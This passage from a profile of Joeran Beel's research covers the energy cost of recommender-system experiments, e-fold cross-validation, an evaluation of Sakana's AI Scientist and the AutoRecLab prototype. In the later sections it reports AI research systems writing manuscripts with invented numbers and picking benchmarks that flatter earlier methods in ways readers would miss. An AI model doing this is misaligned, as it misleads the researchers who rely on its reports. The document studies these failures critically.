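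Wegmeth and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it covers only electricity and not, for instance, the manufacture of the computers. It also leaves out transformers, which featured in 55% of full papers at RecSys 2024. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models and are usually more demanding to run. These omissions lower the estimate, but the answers about overhead vary so widely that the true figure could still be above or below it.

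The best-known result, that deep-learning papers emit 42 times as much as papers using traditional algorithms, comes from comparing single runs rather than papers. A deep-learning run on 2023 data and hardware caused 294.9 g of emissions, and a traditional run on 2013 data and hardware caused 7.09 g. The 42-fold difference therefore combines the effects of new algorithms, larger datasets and different computers. On the 2023 datasets alone, deep learning used about eight times as much electricity per run as traditional algorithms (0.68 kWh against 0.09 kWh), which is a more useful comparison for a researcher choosing between the two today.

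The extra energy did not produce better recommendations on average. One traditional method, UserKNN, scored about as well as the deep-learning model MacridVAE while using a sixtieth of the energy. The tests again used default settings, and the authors accept that tuning could change the scores. They do not want researchers to give up deep learning.

A method that takes little electricity to train can also take more to use. Training MacridVAE took 1.75 kWh, against 0.0004 kWh for SVD, a traditional algorithm. Producing recommendations for all users then took 0.04 kWh with MacridVAE and 0.28 kWh with SVD, so by the eighth round of recommendations SVD had used more electricity in total. This matters little for a paper, but it can matter for a company, which may produce new recommendations every day.

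The group's two campaigns are in some tension. The design in its stability proposal requires 13,500 runs, one for each combination of 15 algorithms, five datasets, 20 settings, three data splits and three seeds. At 0.45 kWh each, the runs would use 6,075 kWh, about as much as the group estimates for an entire deep-learning paper, including failed attempts. Lighter algorithms would reduce this considerably.

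### Stopping cross-validation early

Another way to save energy is to stop a test when further runs would hardly change the result. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts, or folds, and train the algorithm ten times, each time keeping a different part for testing. Averaging the ten scores makes the result less dependent on one lucky division, but training ten times uses more energy than training once.

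Mahlich, Vente and Beel (2024), in *From Theory to Practice*, introduced e-fold cross-validation, which decides during testing how many rounds to run. After each round, the software calculates the standard deviation of the scores so far, a measure of how widely they vary, and ends the test once this has consistently fallen or stayed stable. With ten machine-learning algorithms on 15 datasets, the method needed four fewer rounds on average than the full test, which has a fixed number of rounds, and saved about 40% of the energy. On the larger datasets, its results differed from the full test's by less than 2%.

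The savings were larger for recommender systems. In *e-Fold Cross-Validation for Recommender-System Evaluation*, Baumgart, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024) tested the method with five algorithms on six datasets. It used 41.5% of the energy of ten-fold cross-validation, and its results differed by 1.81% on average. That is accurate enough to discard a poor algorithm but may not be enough to separate two good ones, since scores of 0.800 and 0.810 are only 1.25% apart. The method saves energy only for researchers who would otherwise run the full cross-validation. The most common approach at RecSys 2023 was a single split into training and test data, which needs only one round.

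## What has he found and argued about AI that does research?

Since 2024 Beel has studied AI systems that could design and run experiments themselves. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, edits and runs code to test them, writes papers on the results and reviews those papers. Beel and his co-authors use the term Artificial Research Intelligence (ARI) for AI that can do all of this on its own.

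In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested how close the system came. Min-Yen Kan was Beel's host in Singapore, and Moritz Baumgart, then an undergraduate at Siegen, worked on the project remotely. Kan's group, WING, found good uses for the system but also weaknesses "that need much handholding from us." SIGIR Forum (2025), the newsletter of the ACM's group for research on search engines and related systems, published the article under "Opinion Papers", although much of it reports an experiment.

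### Twelve ideas, seven manuscripts

The AI Scientist needs a working program in a special format as a starting point. The team wrote one that predicts film ratings on MovieLens-100k, a dataset of 100,000 ratings. They asked the system for research on reducing the energy use of recommender systems and gave it two example ideas, including the Siegen group's own e-fold cross-validation. The AI Scientist, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, added ten more ideas.

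The system checked whether an idea was new by searching the literature database Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, looking at up to ten results per query. It labeled an idea as novel if it found no clear match. All twelve ideas got this label, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training on a few examples at a time, and e-fold cross-validation, which the group had already published under that name. The system did not label every idea as novel automatically, since it had rejected some in earlier trials.

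A coding assistant called Aider then revised the program up to five times for each idea. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In the other seven, the first revision added an average of 529 characters (8%) to a 6,260-character program, and the fifth added 21. The average increase per revision works out at about 2.6% from the figures in the article's table, but the abstract gives it as 8%.

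Some of the experiments that ran were also wrong. The AI Scientist's experiment on e-fold cross-validation was meant to compare two, three, four and five folds but used two every time. The AI Scientist also failed to rerun the standard method, and the results made e-fold cross-validation look more accurate than the full test it is meant to approximate. Another manuscript claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116. The AI Scientist did not check whether the difference was due to chance or discuss the increase in memory use.

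Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults, such as missing figures or the words "Conclusions Here" in place of a conclusion. Only five of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later.

The study used one dataset, one template and one topic, so its failure rate cannot be generalized. Papoyan (2025) got similar results in *AI Scientist in Practice*, where three of eight runs failed and the system labeled four of five familiar ideas as novel. But Papoyan was a student at Siegen and used the same dataset and almost the same task, so this is a useful repeat that doesn't test the findings more widely.

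### What a $6 paper costs

The team paid OpenAI $42 in fees, or $6 for each of the seven manuscripts. They spent about 25 hours on the work, 15 writing the template and about ten on the example ideas, checking and refinement. That is roughly 3.5 hours per manuscript, or 4.3 including the five hours spent installing the system. Beel and colleagues estimated that a comparable paper would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, so they estimated that using the AI Scientist was 3 to 11 times faster.

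The human times are guesses, and the calculation counts every manuscript as a finished paper. If only the three manuscripts without wrong or invented numbers are counted, the figures rise to $14 and more than eight hours per paper, which is not much faster than an experienced researcher. But most of the human time went into the template, which the team could have reused for more papers.

The AI Scientist's reviews were less convincing. It recommended rejecting all seven of its own manuscripts, often because they used only one small dataset, which was the team's choice, and it missed the serious errors. The team then gave it ten papers written by people, five that human reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. According to the article, the AI Scientist rejected nine, including four of the accepted papers, and accepted only one, which the human reviewers had rejected. These statements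 conflict, because in that case it must have rejected all five accepted papers, not four. Depending on which statement is wrong, it agreed with the human reviewers on either four or six papers, while rejecting all ten would have matched their decisions on five.

### "A significant leap forward"

Beel and his co-authors compared the manuscripts to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They also called the system "a significant leap forward", because almost nobody had automated research a few years earlier. They recommended that conferences and journals reject fully AI-generated papers for now and review this position regularly.

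They regarded the flaws as technical problems that developers could solve. They predicted that future versions would reliably generate ideas, carry out complex experiments and draft good papers with little supervision. Elsewhere in the article they call the system's inability to judge its own results "a fundamental limitation", which is hard to reconcile with their optimism unless they meant a limitation of the 2024 version.

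Their main proposal was that AI-generated research should come with a complete log of prompts, code changes and abandoned runs, so that readers could see how many attempts came before a good score. Authors would also tag text as "Generated" if AI wrote it, "Edited" if AI wrote it and a person revised it, or "Suggested" if a person wrote it from an AI's suggestion. Tags are easier to evade than logs because an author can hide the use of AI by leaving them out. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes the related argument that science needs new ways to see what AI agents did, establish who is responsible and verify the results.

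The team also wanted benchmarks for AI researchers and a conference competition in which reviewers would judge AI and human papers without knowing which was which. Because students could hand in AI-written assignments, the team recommended that universities hold oral exams and ask for intermediate drafts.

One of the worries Beel and his co-authors raise rests on a discredited study. Their February 2025 preprint cited work by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, for the claim that 82% of scientists were less satisfied with their work after adopting AI. In May 2025 MIT disowned the study and said it had no confidence in the data. The preprint's results on the AI Scientist do not depend on that study.

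Later in 2025 Beel and Kan spoke to *Nature* for an article about AI-generated papers and plagiarism. Beel argued that an algorithmic search is too simple a test of originality, because it can miss relevant work and similar ideas in different words. The article also covered an analysis by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, who found that up to a third of the AI-generated papers they tested reused earlier ideas without credit. Sakana's team replied that many of these cases were omissions that human authors often make too. Beel later compared the problem with his spam tests on Google Scholar. He thought algorithmic shortcuts could distort who gets credit for research in both cases.

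### How the forecast has held up

The first test came within weeks of the preprint. A second version of the AI Scientist produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and reviewers accepted one without knowing that AI had written it. Sakana then withdrew it, as planned, to avoid ethical problems. In *From AutoRecSys to AutoRecLab*, Beel, Gipp and colleagues (2025) called the acceptance "a historic milestone" and described the papers as the system's autonomous work. But Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that people had picked out the most promising work at each major stage. The test therefore shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper when people chose among its attempts, but not how often it would do so alone.

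*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes how the team built and tested the AI Scientist. The journal accepted a paper about the system, not one that the system wrote.

Other researchers looked for methodological failures in the second AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. When given a list of benchmarks, the systems tended to choose those on which earlier methods had already done well, or took the first few on the list. A reader of the finished paper would have trouble noticing this. The researchers audited records of the systems' decisions to find where things went wrong, which is a good reason to keep the logs Beel and his co-authors wanted.

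### The call for AutoRecLab

In October 2025 Beel and four co-authors applied these ideas to their own field, recommender systems. They argued that AutoRecSys tools choose algorithms and settings within an experiment that a person has designed. They wanted an "AutoRecLab" that would also find the research question, read the literature, design the experiment, interpret the results and draft the paper. People would supervise most of the work at first, and AI agents would eventually do it mostly on their own.

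The call repeats the earlier proposals for logs, benchmarks and competitions, and also proposes special conference tracks where researchers could openly submit AI-generated papers. The authors say that ChatGPT wrote the first draft from a long prompt that included several research papers, and that they then edited and checked it. Under their tagging scheme, the text would count as "Edited".

Their most original argument is that an autonomous lab is itself a recommender system. Suppose an algorithm has done well on film ratings. The lab could test it on book ratings, which would probably confirm the result, or try a new idea that may fail. A film recommender must also choose between safe and unfamiliar suggestions, and researchers have developed methods for balancing the two. The comparison is useful, but it does not show that these methods would work well for research. A recommender gets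 feedback from clicks within seconds, while the value of a research result may take years to become clear.

Beel and colleagues considered the objection that recommender research is unusually hard to automate because it depends on human behavior and on tests with live users. They replied that people had said similar things about other fields, and that an AI able to propose biomedical experiments could surely propose a recommendation algorithm. Their reply addresses whether AI can come up with ideas, but not how it would test them with live users. Even with good ideas, a lab that tests only on stored data could miss what users like, as happened with such tests at Docear.

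### A prototype at a dollar a run

*AutoRecLab* (Baumgart, Meister and colleagues, 2026), which Beel co-authored, presents a first prototype that turns a written request into an experiment in three stages.

First, a language model turns the request into two lists of requirements. The full list covers everything the user asked for. The shorter one describes a small, fast version, usually with one dataset and one simple algorithm.

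In the second stage, the software writes a program for the small version. It looks up the documentation of the recommender libraries, because language models often invent commands that do not exist, and checks the code for certain errors before running it. A language model then reads the code and its output and decides which requirements the program meets and whether it has bugs. The score is:

S = requirements met / all requirements in the short list

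A program that meets seven of eight requirements scores 0.875. The software keeps its earlier attempts and chooses one to repair or improve. It usually chooses the one with the highest score, but sometimes chooses one at random in case the highest-scoring attempt can't be improved further. It stops when a program scores 1 or after a set number of attempts.

In the third stage, the software expands the best prototype step by step to cover the full list. The user gets the code, plots, logs and a summary.

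In one demonstration, the team asked how the results on MovieLens change when researchers convert star ratings into simple likes at different cut-off points. AutoRecLab drew up 22 requirements and wrote 169 lines of code, for $0.76 in fees. For the main test, they had it compare six standard algorithms on one dataset at a time, with three runs for each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Best prototype score in each run | Final programs classed as bug-free | Total cost |
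|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 0.89, 0.84, 0.375 | 3 of 3 | $3.27 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.60, 0.875, 0.857 | 3 of 3 | $2.84 |
| Amazon video games | 0.56, 0.45, 0.40 | 2 of 3 | $2.95 |

The nine runs cost $9.06, or about $1 each. None of the prototypes scored 1, and four still had bugs, but the third stage produced a program classed as bug-free in eight of the nine runs. Baumgart and colleagues give no scores for the final programs. The cost appears to cover only the language model's fees, not electricity, although the last stage of each successful run took between 16 and 34 hours, mostly to run the generated code.

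Eight out of nine is a good result for the software, but it does not measure the quality of the research. The authors say that some of the analyses were not scientifically meaningful, without saying how many, and that S does not guarantee correctness. A program can split the data, train six algorithms and report every score the user asked for, and still give a misleading answer because it chose its settings on the test data. All nine runs were also versions of one fairly simple task. In a separate test, AutoRecLab reproduced the general pattern that the Siegen group had found in its work on random seeds.

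The prototype covers much less than the 2025 call envisaged. It does not search the literature or write papers, and researchers still have to design the experiment, inspect the code, interpret the results and decide when a user study is needed. Its narrower scope gives it an advantage over the AI Scientist, because the user chooses the question and the software doesn't have to assess whether an idea is new.

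### Why still do a PhD?

On September 27, 2026, Beel gave a keynote to doctoral students at RecSys in Minneapolis. In its title, which he called deliberately provocative, he asked why anyone should spend four years on a PhD when AI does recommender-systems experiments for $1. Part of the answer may be that, with the prototype, the $1 covers only carrying out an experiment, and the student still has to decide whether it was the right one. The next day's workshop program included a new version of the AutoRecLab call, whose title gave the price of a whole paper as $20.

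In another recent paper, Beel makes the related argument that AI scientists cannot fully defend their choice of method against relevant alternatives they never considered. He accepts that they can plan and run experiments and produce findings that laboratory tests or formal proofs support. He wants researchers to build an atlas of the "methodological design space", the range of methods that a study could have used.

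Beel's criticism of nDCG scores implies that people often fail this test too. An atlas would help them as much as it would help AI, and much of his objection might no longer apply to an AI that could consult a good one.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives a different reason for researchers to choose their own methods, even if AI can suggest good ones. People can check only the methods they understand, and looking for a method teaches them about the problem. The paper therefore advises early-career researchers to look for methods themselves first and to adopt one only once they can judge whether it fits. This argument would still apply if a doctoral student's AI could justify every choice it made.
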